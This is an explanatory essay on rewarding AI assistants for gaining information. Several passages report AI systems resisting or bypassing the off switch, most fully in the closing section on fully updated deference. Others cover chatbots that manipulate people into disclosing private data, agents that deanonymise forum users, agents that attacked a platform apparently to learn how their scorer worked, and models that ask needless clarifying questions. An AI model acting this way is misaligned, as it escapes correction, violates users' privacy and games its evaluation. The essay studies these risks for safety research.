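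A more natural solution is to let her tell the assistant what she prefers. With free communication in both directions, there is always a best plan in which the assistant hides nothing and she takes what she sees at face value. A channel that carried only the assistant's messages would not remove the assistant's incentive to hide things, because the missing information is hers.

Emmons and colleagues found two other incentives to interfere. An assistant that cannot tell the user what it knows may convey it by hiding options, such as software versions that won't work on her machine. An assistant may also give an error-prone user a short summary instead of the full details, because she will choose better with less to read.

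These proofs describe what the best assistant would do in certain games. They don't show how often real assistants face such incentives or act on them. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's strategy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. Few users of a real assistant would know its strategy that well.

### Learning what people would rather keep private

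Private information can cause harm long after an AI has collected it, when someone uses it or passes it on. An information reward does not depend on how sensitive the information is. If both questions start at even odds, an AI earns the same 1 bit for learning whether a user is pregnant as for learning whether she prefers tea or coffee.

In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested how much personal information a chatbot can get from people when instructed to seek it. They randomly assigned 502 participants to 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four sets of instructions. The benign chatbot only chatted. The direct one asked for personal details in every exchange. The "user-benefit" chatbot was meant to answer the participant's request first and then ask. The "reciprocal" chatbot did the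 same but also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

All three prying chatbots collected significantly more personal details than the benign one. Over 90% of the people who talked to them disclosed something, compared with 24% of those given a form that offered a more personalised chat in return for details. The benign chatbot rarely asked for anything, so some of the difference between the chatbots only shows that people answer when asked.

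Among the prying chatbots, the direct and user-benefit versions collected the most details, but participants showed discomfort in 34% and 19% of conversations with them, respectively, and many lied to them. The researchers confirmed that 40 people had given false details, and 33 of them had talked to one of these two versions. The reciprocal chatbot collected fewer details, but nobody reported discomfort with it, people trusted it about as much as the benign one, and four of the 40 had talked to it.

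A reward for the number of details disclosed would therefore favour blunt questioning. A reward for information gain gives less weight to answers that are likely to be false, so it could favour the sympathetic manner, which people are less likely to notice or resist. A more accurate measure of information might make the chatbot more manipulative. The experiment doesn't test this directly, since the chatbots followed written instructions and weren't rewarded for information.

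An AI can also learn private things without asking about them. Language models can infer a person's age, income, sex and location from ordinary text, according to earlier research reviewed in *Beyond PII* (2025). In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent try to identify 338 users of the forum Hacker News. They removed names and direct links from the users' posts, then gave the agent a summary of each user and access to web search. It identified 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 per profile. To check the answers, the researchers had to choose users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and such people are easier to identify than most.

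The same agent analysed interviews that an AI had conducted with scientists about how they use AI. Anthropic had removed some identifying details before publishing them. From 33 interviews in which scientists discussed their past research, the agent named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of these identifications correct but could not confirm them. An AI interviewer that asks only about someone's work may therefore still collect enough information for another program to identify them.

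An assistant that already knows a secret can give it away without stating it. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, gave five current models the stored memories of invented users and asked them to reply to routine messages, such as a request for hotel preferences. In one case, the reply never mentioned the user's diabetes but asked for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. Another language model then read the exchange and guessed what the user might want to keep private.

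Huang and colleagues tested five models on 950 cases covering ten sensitive facts about health, religion and money. When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the sensitive fact in less than 1% of cases. But a language model reading their replies included the fact in its top three guesses in 16% to 25% of cases, after the researchers subtracted how often it made the same guess about a user without that secret. For the other two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, the figures were 27% and 37%. Each case counts as a leak if any of five replies gave the fact away, so the risk from a single reply is lower. A hotel clerk might also notice less than a language model asked to guess.

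Researchers have paid little attention to this kind of leak. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks in language models, reports that only 5.8% of published work addresses indirect inference of personal attributes.

### Prices, consent and permitted channels

Designers already penalise many systems for each question they ask. The penalty accounts for the user's time, but if only questions are penalised, the assistant has more reason to learn in ways that she can't see. In the cluster example, the option where the user tells the assistant her preferences scores 0.5 higher than the disguise. If the designer subtracts 0.6 for each question and nothing for a false display, the disguise scores 0.1 higher. If the designer also counts being misled as a harm of 1, asking scores higher again. The penalty therefore has to depend on how a method affects the person, whether or not the method looks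 like a question.

It is hard to decide how large that penalty should be. The right size depends on how much a driver minds a car nudging into her lane, which is one of her preferences, and the car can't learn this by nudging. Designers could ask drivers in advance, although people may misjudge how they would feel.

Designers can't treat every setback an AI system causes as a harm. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gu et al., 2026) describes an AI coach that sometimes lets people learning to race drones make mistakes so that they can later fly without help. In a study with 33 people, it reduced lap times by 27.9% on average, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other AI coaches. A penalty for setbacks that ignored what the learners gained would have ruled out the best coach. Unlike these learners, a driver may gain nothing when a self-driving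 car in the next lane tests how they react.

Even an objective that measures harm correctly can permit serious harm to one person when it helps many others. Suppose an experiment harms one user by 20 units but improves the service by 0.001 units for each of a million others. The total benefit is 1,000 units, so an objective that adds up all harms and benefits favours the experiment. Requiring the user's consent would let her veto it, however many others would benefit.

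Consent works best when an AI system gathers information by asking questions, because the person can decline to answer. It works badly on the road, where a self-driving car has no way to ask other drivers for permission. A driver who agreed to a test would also start watching for it, so the car would learn little about how attentive she normally is.

People can also answer willingly without knowing what they are agreeing to. Participants in Zhan and colleagues' experiment chose what to disclose, but they learned only afterwards, when they could withdraw their data, that the chatbots were designed to extract it. Some people also reveal details about friends and relatives, who have not agreed to this. Someone who lets a company publish an interview does not necessarily agree to be identified from it.

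Even informed consent may not make a use of information acceptable. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a survey in which 300 American ChatGPT users rated different ways of sharing chat histories. Consent and anonymisation made sharing seem more appropriate but did not fully make up for a sensitive recipient or purpose.

A designer can instead reward the system only for information it gets through permitted channels, such as questions the user can refuse. The cooking assistant would then get no reward for watching her react to nuts, so no value of $w$ would give it an incentive to serve them. This is safer than a penalty for harm because it doesn't depend on weighing information against harm correctly.

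Withholding an information reward removes only the incentive that the reward creates. The assistant in the cluster example receives no such reward, so withholding one would change nothing. Its designers would have to stop it from altering the display and give the user an easy way to say what she wants.

Approved channels can also carry information that nobody meant to share. The replies in Huang and colleagues' study went through an approved channel to the right recipient, and telling the models to protect privacy removed far more of the explicit mentions of secrets than of the clues to them. A better reply might ask whether the hotel room has a refrigerator without saying what it is for. Designers can look for remaining clues by having another model guess the secrets from the replies, as Huang and colleagues did, but this only tests for secrets that the designers thought to include.

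A rule about which channels an AI system may use to gather information also needs technical barriers to enforce it, even if the system isn't trained with a reward for gaining information. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research organisation METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their evaluation's scorer worked, though OpenAI is not known to have trained them with such a reward.

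## From training to new people and new tasks

Suppose a company trains the cooking assistant on simulated users who have a fixed taste, don't mention it at first, and always answer truthfully. The assistant learns to open with a well-chosen question. Its success in training does not show which goal it has learned, because at least three goals would produce the same behaviour: finding out what this person wants, asking questions, and making the classifier that sets its reward confident. During training, every question brings a truthful answer, and every answer makes the classifier more confident. With real users, the three goals can lead to different behaviour:

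| The user | If the goal is to find out what she wants | If the goal is to ask questions | If the goal is a confident classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has already said she wants mild food | Has nothing left to ask about spice | Asks anyway | Gets her to repeat it if the classifier missed it |
| Has no settled view | Learns that either would do | Keeps asking | Pushes her towards one answer |
| Declines to answer | Looks elsewhere, perhaps in her old orders | Rephrases the question | Writes as though she had answered |

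Even with the goal the company intended, an assistant can cause trouble when a user declines to answer. If its only goal is to learn her taste, it has a reason to get around her refusal, because learning what people want doesn't require caring about it.

If an assistant learned the wrong one of these goals, that would be goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

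Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found a closer parallel in DeepMind's language model Gopher. They showed it ten example conversations in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Gopher did well on expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, it still asked at least one question before answering.

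Gopher only had examples in its prompt. Researchers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to ask questions, and some have tested whether those models also ask unnecessary ones.

### When the request is already clear

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a method called CIGAsk. The model answered questions about financial tables, and some of the questions were ambiguous. A user might ask for a company's "operating loss carryforward" when the table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. GPT-4o played the user and knew which year she meant. The reward had three parts:

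- a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the final answer matched the correct one
- an information reward for each clarifying question
- a bonus of 0.3 for asking when the request was ambiguous, and a penalty of 0.3 for failing to ask then or for asking when the request was clear

The information reward compares how probable the correct answer $y^*$ is with and without the user's reply $u$:

$$IG = \ln P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h, u) - \ln P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h)$$

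Here $h$ is the conversation up to and including the question, and $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the model assigns. If the reply "2019" raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.9, the gain is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. The designers then multiply this gain by 0.3. Kong and colleagues rewarded any reply that changed the model's next action, but this formula rewards only replies that make the correct answer more likely, so it needs an answer key.

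When Li and colleagues measured the gain with the model they were training instead of a frozen copy, its score fell from 0.795 to 0.607, and the share of ambiguous requests it asked about fell from 87% to 23%. They report one training run for each version, but the drop is large and supports the suspicion that an information reward becomes unreliable when the model being trained also measures the gain.

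The penalty for needless questions is meant to make the model seek information rather than ask for the sake of asking, but it only partly worked. The trained model still asked for clarification on 26% of clear requests. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so roughly three in five of the requests it asked about were already clear. Leaving out the information reward lowered the share of clear requests it asked about to 16.7%, but its answers also got worse.

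When Li and colleagues repeated the training with another model, Gemma-2-9B, it asked questions in response to 81.3% of ambiguous requests and 3.1% of clear ones. The same reward and data therefore produced one model that rarely asked needless questions and another that often did, so a designer can't predict from the reward alone which kind of model training will produce.

The evidence of transfer to new tasks is weaker. Li and colleagues say that their method transfers to two other sets of ambiguous questions, but they retrained the model on each set. They held out only two collections of general-knowledge questions. On these, the model asked for clarification 5.6% and 9.4% of the time, so it had not learned to ask every time. It also answered slightly better than the original model, scoring 56.2 against 54.0 and 25.9 against 25.1. But the model had to answer directly to get those scores,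 so they don't show whether its questions help on a new kind of task.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used a reward with no penalty for needless questions. The model earned a point for writing out its reasoning and a clarifying question in the right format, and at most part of a point if it left out the question. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored the question for qualities such as relevance and clarity. A model that had learned only to ask good-looking questions would have scored very well.

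Acikgoz and colleagues trained the model on about 25,000 deliberately ambiguous conversations about tasks such as booking hotels and trains. Its success rate with a simulated user rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, even though the reward did not depend on completing the booking. Conversation length also fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8, so the model was not padding the conversations. But the researchers built the training conversations and the tests from the same part of the same dataset, holding nothing out. They warn that in other settings the model might learn to ask overlong or repetitive questions.

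### Questions a person can answer

An assistant can also ask for information that is missing from the request but that the user doesn't know. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model ask a simulated user up to five questions before GPT-4o wrote a professional document. The documents came from 25 fields, such as medicine and law. The model saw the goal and the basic facts. Text hidden from the model described the procedure an expert would follow and what the finished document should contain. A question earned 1 point if the simulated user had to draw on the hidden text to answer it, and 0 otherwise.

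The documents scored 0.65 out of 1 on a checklist of requirements when the trained model asked the questions, compared with 0.50 when the same model asked before training and 0.51 when GPT-4o asked. Huang and colleagues used a single benchmark and describe no separate set of test tasks, so the result isn't evidence of transfer.

Their formula also has two weaknesses. A second question that brings out the same hidden sentence earns another point, and the simulated user can read an expert's procedure that a real user may never have seen. For a teacher who wanted a maths plan for six- and seven-year-olds, the trained model asked how it could create a flexible framework for lesson plans. The simulated user can answer this from the hidden text, but a real teacher might say that she had come to find that out.

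Three human annotators preferred the trained model's questions in 62% of comparisons with OpenAI's o3-mini, and o3-mini's in 20%. But the researchers had told them to favour questions that would inspire a brainstorming session, and a question can do that without being easy to answer.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, built answerability into the reward. Their model reads an incomplete report of a software bug and writes a set of questions. It earns the average of four scores:

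- how few of the questions ask for something already in the report
- how few are generic or repeat each other
- how many have an answer in the full version of the report
- how far they concern the kinds of detail that most help a coding agent to fix bugs

A set of questions that fails one check earns nothing for later checks. This makes it harder to earn reward by asking questions that are easy to answer but add nothing, such as a request for an error code that the report already gives.

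The researchers trained the model on bugs from one group of software projects and tested it on 250 bugs from others. A simulated user answered its questions, and a separate agent then tried to fix the bug:

| What the agent had | Bugs fixed | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete report only | 22.4% | 0 |
| Answers to GPT-5's questions | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Answers to the trained model's questions | 36.8% | 3.0 |
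| Full report | 41.6% | 0 |

The trained model and GPT-5 differed by only three bugs, but the trained model asked far fewer questions. In one case it asked none, while GPT-5 asked only questions that the full report could not answer. This is a small sign that the trained model had learned more than a habit of asking. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the answerability score from the reward, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, hardly more than with no questions. But answerability was still hard to learn, and even with the full reward, only about 37% of the model's questions had an answer in the full report.

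### What people leave out and what would help

To find out which details help most, Vijayvargiya and colleagues rewrote bug reports to remove different kinds of detail and let an agent attempt 700 of the rewritten versions. They then estimated how much each kind of detail contributed to success, averaged over the combinations in which it could appear. Separately, they counted what was missing from 112 real reports that experts had rated as badly incomplete:

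| Kind of detail | Reports that lack it | Share of the total contribution |
|---|---|---|
| What error occurs | 65% or 33% | 34.0% |
| How to make the fix | 37% | 18.4% |
| Software version and settings | 3% | 16.3% |
| How to reproduce the bug | 12% | 14.3% |
| What should happen instead | 33% or 65% | 10.5% |
| Outside documents | 15% | 6.5% |

They conclude that the details people most often omit aren't those that help most. Their text says that 65% of the reports failed to say what should happen instead and 33% lacked information about the error, but their table of frequencies swaps the two figures. If the table is right, the detail people omit most often is also the most useful one, and their conclusion loses its main example. Software versions support the conclusion either way, since people rarely omit them but they help a lot. The estimates of how much each detail helps are all rough,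 and their margins of error overlap.

A reward that counts every missing detail equally gives a model no reason to ask about the useful ones first. Adding a score for useful kinds of detail brings the reward closer to the value of information. When the researchers removed that score, the share of bugs fixed fell from 36.8% to 32.0%.

But the contributions in the table apply to fixing software. About 26% of the trained model's questions concerned errors, compared with 10% of GPT-5's, and that emphasis would be unhelpful in an assistant that plans dinners. Designers would have to estimate new contributions for each kind of task. The test on new projects wasn't completely independent, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues had estimated the contributions from rewritten versions of the same collection of bugs later used for testing.

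### Simulated users and real ones

All these methods relied on simulated conversations in which the user wanted something definite and said so truthfully. Li and colleagues tested a less reliable simulated user by replacing GPT-4o in that role with a much smaller model. They checked its replies for eight ambiguous requests, and only one matched what the user was supposed to mean. For example, a user who meant the first to the second quarter replied "Fiscal Year 2019" when asked which period she was interested in. With this simulated user, the assistant asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests. Training on confused users can teach a model to stop asking, because wrong answers make good questions look useless.

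Real people differ from simulated users in other ways. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on customer-service tasks. The simulators made the tasks too easy, which inflated the agents' success rates, and they gave uniformly positive feedback where people expressed dissatisfaction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulated users made an agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. Changing the simulator changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

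The simulators were also the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. An assistant trained with them may therefore learn less from what these speakers say, although Seshadri and colleagues tested the simulators for evaluating agents, not for training them.

People also talk less than simulated users. In the experiments in *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), people worked largely in silence, while simulated users spoke and responded much more often and frequently described what they were about to do. With real people, an assistant that expects this commentary would have to learn much more by watching. According to *AgentWorld* (2026), a patient user and an impatient, sceptical one expose completely different failures when each asks an agent to send $50 to a friend. Kong and colleagues' tests with other simulated users could not settle how their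 model would cope with quiet, impatient or sceptical people.

A recent trial did put a trained assistant in front of real people. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a small language model to ask about a picture that someone wants an image generator to make. They started with a very detailed description of an image, removed some of the details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant could question a simulated user who knew the full description but never volunteered anything. It then wrote a new description, and its reward was the share of the missing details that this description contained:

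$$u_{\text{rec}} = \frac{\text{missing details recovered}}{\text{details removed}}$$

If the researchers removed four details and the assistant recovered three, it earned 0.75 no matter how many questions it asked. The simulated users differed in patience, and the assistant didn't know when a user would stop answering, so it had a reason to ask about the most important things early.

The researchers then ran a preregistered study, with their analysis planned in advance. In 456 sessions, 76 people wrote their own requests and decided when to stop answering questions. With the trained assistant, participants produced images that matched a reference picture significantly better than with the untrained one, and they needed significantly fewer questions and less time. This is encouraging evidence that the skill can carry over from simulated users to people, because an assistant that had merely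 learned to ask questions would not have asked fewer.

The participants were still easier to serve than many users would be. Each had a picture to match, so every question about it had a right answer they could look up. Someone furnishing a first flat may not have decided what kind of table she wants. The participants also had no reason to mislead the assistant.

### People who gain by misleading the assistant

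When an assistant serves several people at once, some of them may do better by exaggerating. Suppose Ann and Ben share every meal. Ann likes a heat of 6 out of 10 and Ben likes 2. The assistant asks both and cooks at the average. If they both answer honestly, the average is 4. But if Ann says 10, the average is 6, which is what she wants. If Ben expects this, he will say 0, and the average will be 5.

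An assistant that trusts their answers would now be confident that Ann loves extremely hot food and that Ben can't stand any heat, because its model of how people answer doesn't account for why they answer as they do. If its information reward is calculated from its own beliefs, it gets as much reward as it would if the answers were honest.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* extends the assistance game to several people with different preferences. The assistant maximises some combination of everyone's rewards, but each person cares about her own, so she may no longer have a reason to teach it accurately. In one example, two people each demonstrate a path through a small grid, and a standard algorithm infers a single reward function from both demonstrations. One person did best by demonstrating the path she preferred when paired with one partner, but a different path when paired with another.

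Averaging makes exaggeration especially easy, but no rule avoids the problem entirely. The paper adapts a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved about voting in 1973. The theorem concerns rules under which each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. If people care mostly about what the assistant does afterwards and little about the demonstrations, any such rule that doesn't rely on chance must either let one person decide or allow only two possible outcomes.

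Making people live with their own demonstrations can discourage exaggeration. Suppose Ann and Ben each cook for themselves first, while the assistant watches what they eat. To appear to like a heat of 10, Ann has to eat food at 10, which is 4 points hotter than she likes, but every shared meal then moves 2 points closer to her taste, as long as Ben is honest. If her discomfort is proportional to the distance from her favourite heat, she gains by exaggerating only if more than two shared meals follow each meal she cooks for herself. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* studies a version of this in which people take turns controlling a robot and receive the reward from each choice they make.

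This protection suits an assistant that often hands control back to people, but it is weak for one that asks a few questions on the first day and then cooks for a year. It also doesn't work for questions that people answer in words, because Ann gives up nothing by saying "10".

### The same behaviour with different preferences

Even an honest user who answers every question may leave an assistant unable to work out what she wants. Suppose a user says "spicy" nine times out of ten. She may like spicy food and slip up occasionally. Or she may like mild food and have the labels the wrong way round, so that she names the wrong one nine times out of ten. Both explanations predict exactly the same answers. How much the cook learns therefore depends on what it assumed about her before it asked, as these figures for a cook that starts with even odds on her taste show:

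| What the cook assumes about the user | Gain from the first answer (bits) | Most it can gain from any number of answers (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| She is right 90% of the time | 0.531 | 1 |
| There is a 10% chance that she has the labels reversed | 0.320 | 0.531 |
| She is equally likely to have them reversed or not | 0 | 0 |

The cook in the second row can eventually predict her answers almost perfectly, but its belief that she likes spicy food never rises above 0.9. Her answers can't resolve the remaining 0.469 bits of uncertainty. If a designer rewards the cook for information gain, the size of the reward depends on an assumption that her answers can't test.

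Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which stands for what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

$$\pi = p(R)$$

For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into $\pi$. This is because one possible planner follows $\pi$ whatever the person wants. So even an observer who knew exactly how she would behave in every situation couldn't rule out any reward function. Whatever the observer then does on her behalf, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

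A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes things worse, because some absurd explanations are extremely simple:

- She wants nothing, and just happens to behave this way.
- At every moment, she wants to do exactly what she is doing.
- At every moment, she hates what she is doing most of all, and always picks the worst option.

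A realistic account of her behaviour, with ordinary tastes and human biases, takes much longer to write down. Another explanation, about as simple as the realistic one, is that she wants the exact opposite but does the reverse of what would achieve it, like the user with the reversed labels.

One can question this step, because how simple an explanation is depends on the language used to write it. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the realistic account could be the shortest in a contrived programming language. They claim their result only for "reasonable" languages, and nobody has settled exactly which languages those are. But a designer who picked a language to get the right answer would be building the assumption about people into that choice.

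They propose building such assumptions in explicitly. People often agree about when someone has made a mistake, so they must share some assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. Other researchers have modelled particular errors, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and have estimated a person's biases and preferences together. This can work well if the list of errors is right. Asking the user whether she meant what she said may also catch ordinary slips, but her reply is more behaviour to interpret, so it helps only if the assistant assumes something about how she answers such questions.

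A more radical reply is that people often have no complete set of preferences for an assistant to discover. Their wishes are partial and sometimes contradictory, so designers must decide how to combine them. This fits the user with no settled view. But a reward for certainty about her preferences would then measure how closely the assistant reproduced the designers' way of combining her wishes, and she might reject the result.

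Researchers decide what each simulated user wants, so tests with simulated users hide how hard it is to measure what an assistant has learned about a real person's wants. Designers can check whether real users are satisfied with the result, but they have to assume something about how people behave to check the assistant's estimate of how many bits it has learned about what those users want.

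## What changes as the system becomes more capable

Suppose the cooking assistant gets better at everything it does. It needs fewer answers to learn a user's tastes, guesses more of those tastes before asking, and finds more ways to affect her, her records and its own reward. Designers who tuned an information reward on the weaker version can't assume the reward will encourage the same behaviour in the stronger one.

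Most of what we know about how information-seeking changes with capability comes from theorems about idealised agents. Applying these theorems to a future AI system means guessing that the system will meet their assumptions. There are fewer measurements of real models, and most are of models far weaker than the agents in the theorems.

### The reward runs out

If a person's preferences are fixed, she has only a limited amount to reveal. The expected information gains from everything the system observes add up to

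$$\sum_t IG_t = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\theta \mid \text{all observations})\big] \le H(\theta)$$

because entropy can't fall below zero. This limit holds however intelligent the system is, provided that its model of how people behave is correct.

If a user has 20 yes-or-no tastes, a system can learn at most 20 bits about them. The limit is lower if the tastes are correlated, since a system that already knows chilli lovers usually like garlic has less to learn. For AssistanceZero's house-building game, the limit is at most about 1,329 bits.

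A more capable system reaches the limit of what it can learn sooner. If a user has 20 unrelated tastes, the assistant starts with even odds on each, and her answers are right 90% of the time, there are 20 bits to learn. Asking about every taste once yields an expected 10.6 bits, a second round yields 4.2 more, and a third yields 2.4. Less than 3 bits then remain for the rest of the time the assistant works for her.

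What the system does after learning depends on the role its designers gave information-seeking. If they added an information bonus to a task reward, the bonus shrinks as the system learns, and the task reward becomes the main influence on its behaviour. An information reward should work this way, as a temporary incentive to learn before acting. If the system seeks information only as a means to another goal, it uses what it has learned to pursue that goal.

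If information is the sole objective, the system has no reason to stop seeking it. The remaining uncertainty may be only a thousandth of a bit, but nothing else earns any reward, so a maximiser would try to remove even that, regardless of the consequences. A weak assistant can only ask the user again, but a stronger one could search her medical records or question everyone she has ever eaten with.

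If the user's preferences changed, the system would have more to learn. Suppose each of the 20 tastes has a 1% chance of flipping every day, and the designer rewards every bit learned about the user's current tastes. A system that already knows them all can learn 1.6 bits a day by checking for changes, so in less than two weeks it gains more than the original 20 bits. If it could make her tastes less stable, so that each had a 10% chance of flipping every day, it would gain 9.4 bits a day. Few assistants today could affect how often a person changes her mind about 20 things at once, so the incentive matters more as the system's influence grows.

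A reward for learning what any other agent wants has an even simpler loophole. A system that can build AI agents could choose 20 tastes for each one by tossing coins, without looking at the results, and then interview the agents. Each truthful answer would give the system real information about what another agent wants, so it would earn the reward even if information were measured perfectly.

A designer can close both loopholes by rewarding only information about what a fixed list of people wanted at the start. Once the system has learned all of this, it can earn no more reward, so it needs another reason to treat those people well.

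### Asking gives way to inference

A system that predicts people well gains little from their answers. The gain from a 90% reliable answer falls from 0.531 bits at even odds to 0.211 when the system is already 90% sure, 0.025 when it is 99% sure and 0.0025 when it is 99.9% sure. If the designer subtracts the equivalent of 0.1 bits for each question, the system still asks when it is 90% sure but not when it is 99% sure.

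For most questions about dinner, this is an improvement, because the user gets the right meal without being interrupted. But the bonus shrinks just as fast when a mistake would be dangerous. In the drinks example from earlier, almond milk is worth 1 to someone without a nut allergy and −20 to someone with one, and a plain drink is worth 0.5 to both. Suppose better prediction has lowered the estimated probability of an allergy from 5% to 1%. Without asking, the assistant's best choice is now almond milk, with an expected payoff of 0.79. Asking first raises the expected payoff to 0.925, so the question is worth 0.135 to the user, although it yields only 0.025 bits of information.

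A helper that calculates the value of information would ask about nut allergies, but an assistant whose only reason to ask is the information bonus, less the same 0.1-bit penalty, would not, because the expected bonus is smaller than the penalty. With a million users like this one, the second assistant would give almond milk to about 10,000 people with nut allergies.

A designer can also give the system a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose the reward counts only what the system learns from a user's replies. If it reads her old orders first, it has less to learn from her replies, so it earns more by asking first and reading the orders afterwards. She then has to answer questions that her orders would have settled. This incentive grows as the system gets better at reading old orders, because it loses more reward by reading them first.

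Experiments so far give mixed evidence on whether more capable models ask fewer questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' models asked fewer when they reasoned for longer, but in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' software test, GPT-5 asked more than the model trained for the task. How often a model asks seems to depend heavily on its training as well as on its ability to predict the answer.

Lermen and colleagues showed that models can infer some things without asking, such as the identities of forum users. Someone's identity is easier to verify than what they want, though, and even a perfect forecast of their behaviour would not show which actions reflect their wishes and which are mistakes. When a system infers instead of asking, the person also loses a chance to correct it or refuse to answer.

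### The off switch

The human's power to stop a system may also depend on the system's uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot with a plan whose value to a human, $U$, it doesn't know. The robot can do one of three things:

- carry out the plan at once, bypassing the human
- propose the plan and wait, so that she can allow it or switch the robot off
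- switch itself off, which is worth 0

The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. If she is rational and knows the plan's value to her, $U$, she allows the plan when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Waiting for her decision therefore gives the robot the benefits of a good plan without the losses from a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether $U$ is positive or negative. They compare this with the rule that free information never has negative value to an agent that decides well.

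The advantage can be tiny, however. Suppose the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a positive mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The gain from waiting instead of acting is the expected loss that she would prevent:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(-U, 0)] = \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) - \mu\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The table below shows the gains for a mean of 1. The last column assumes that the human makes the wrong decision at a fixed rate, whatever the stakes, and shows how high that rate can go before the robot does better by ignoring her.

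| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Gain from waiting for a rational human | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.396 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.083 | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.000002 | 0.0002% |

If waiting carries a time penalty of just 0.01, the robot stops consulting even a perfectly rational human somewhere between the second and third rows.

Human error can make it right for a robot to ignore the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. They also study people who make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, and find that the robot keeps deferring to them for longer than in the table. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which the human first communicates her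 preferences. The robot again has no reason to disable the switch if she is fully rational, but if she is not, it will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

A designer might therefore try to keep the robot uncertain on purpose, but this would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when it was only as uncertain as the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but reduced its value to the human, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. A capable system has many actions to choose from, so this remedy sacrifices more value as capability grows, which is also when people need it more.

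These results cover a single decision in which the human's response is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to relying on uncertainty starts from this possibility. He calls the objection the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as a response from his organisation, MIRI, to Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley, CHAI, which favours assistance games.

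Suppose an AI thinks that one of three goals is the right one, with equal odds, and that people know which. Achieving the right goal fully is worth 1 and achieving a wrong one is worth 0. If people switch the AI off and pursue the right goal themselves, they will manage 0.6. The AI's options are then worth:

| What the AI does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Picks a goal now and pursues it | 0.33 |
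| Lets people switch it off | 0.6 |
| Avoids being switched off, watches people until it is 95% sure, then pursues that goal | 0.95 |

An AI that can learn by watching prefers to resist being switched off, while one that can't prefers to let people do it. The better the AI is at learning, the more strongly it prefers to resist. It may resist before it has finished learning, because it can foresee that it will soon know enough.

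The same thing happens in the off-switch game. Suppose the robot's belief about the value of an action has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the robot watches the human until the standard deviation falls to 0.5. If it then decides alone, its expected value is 1.053, compared with 1 for acting at once and 1.083 for letting a rational human decide. If the human makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, the expected value of letting her decide falls to 1.025, so the robot does better by watching and then deciding without her.

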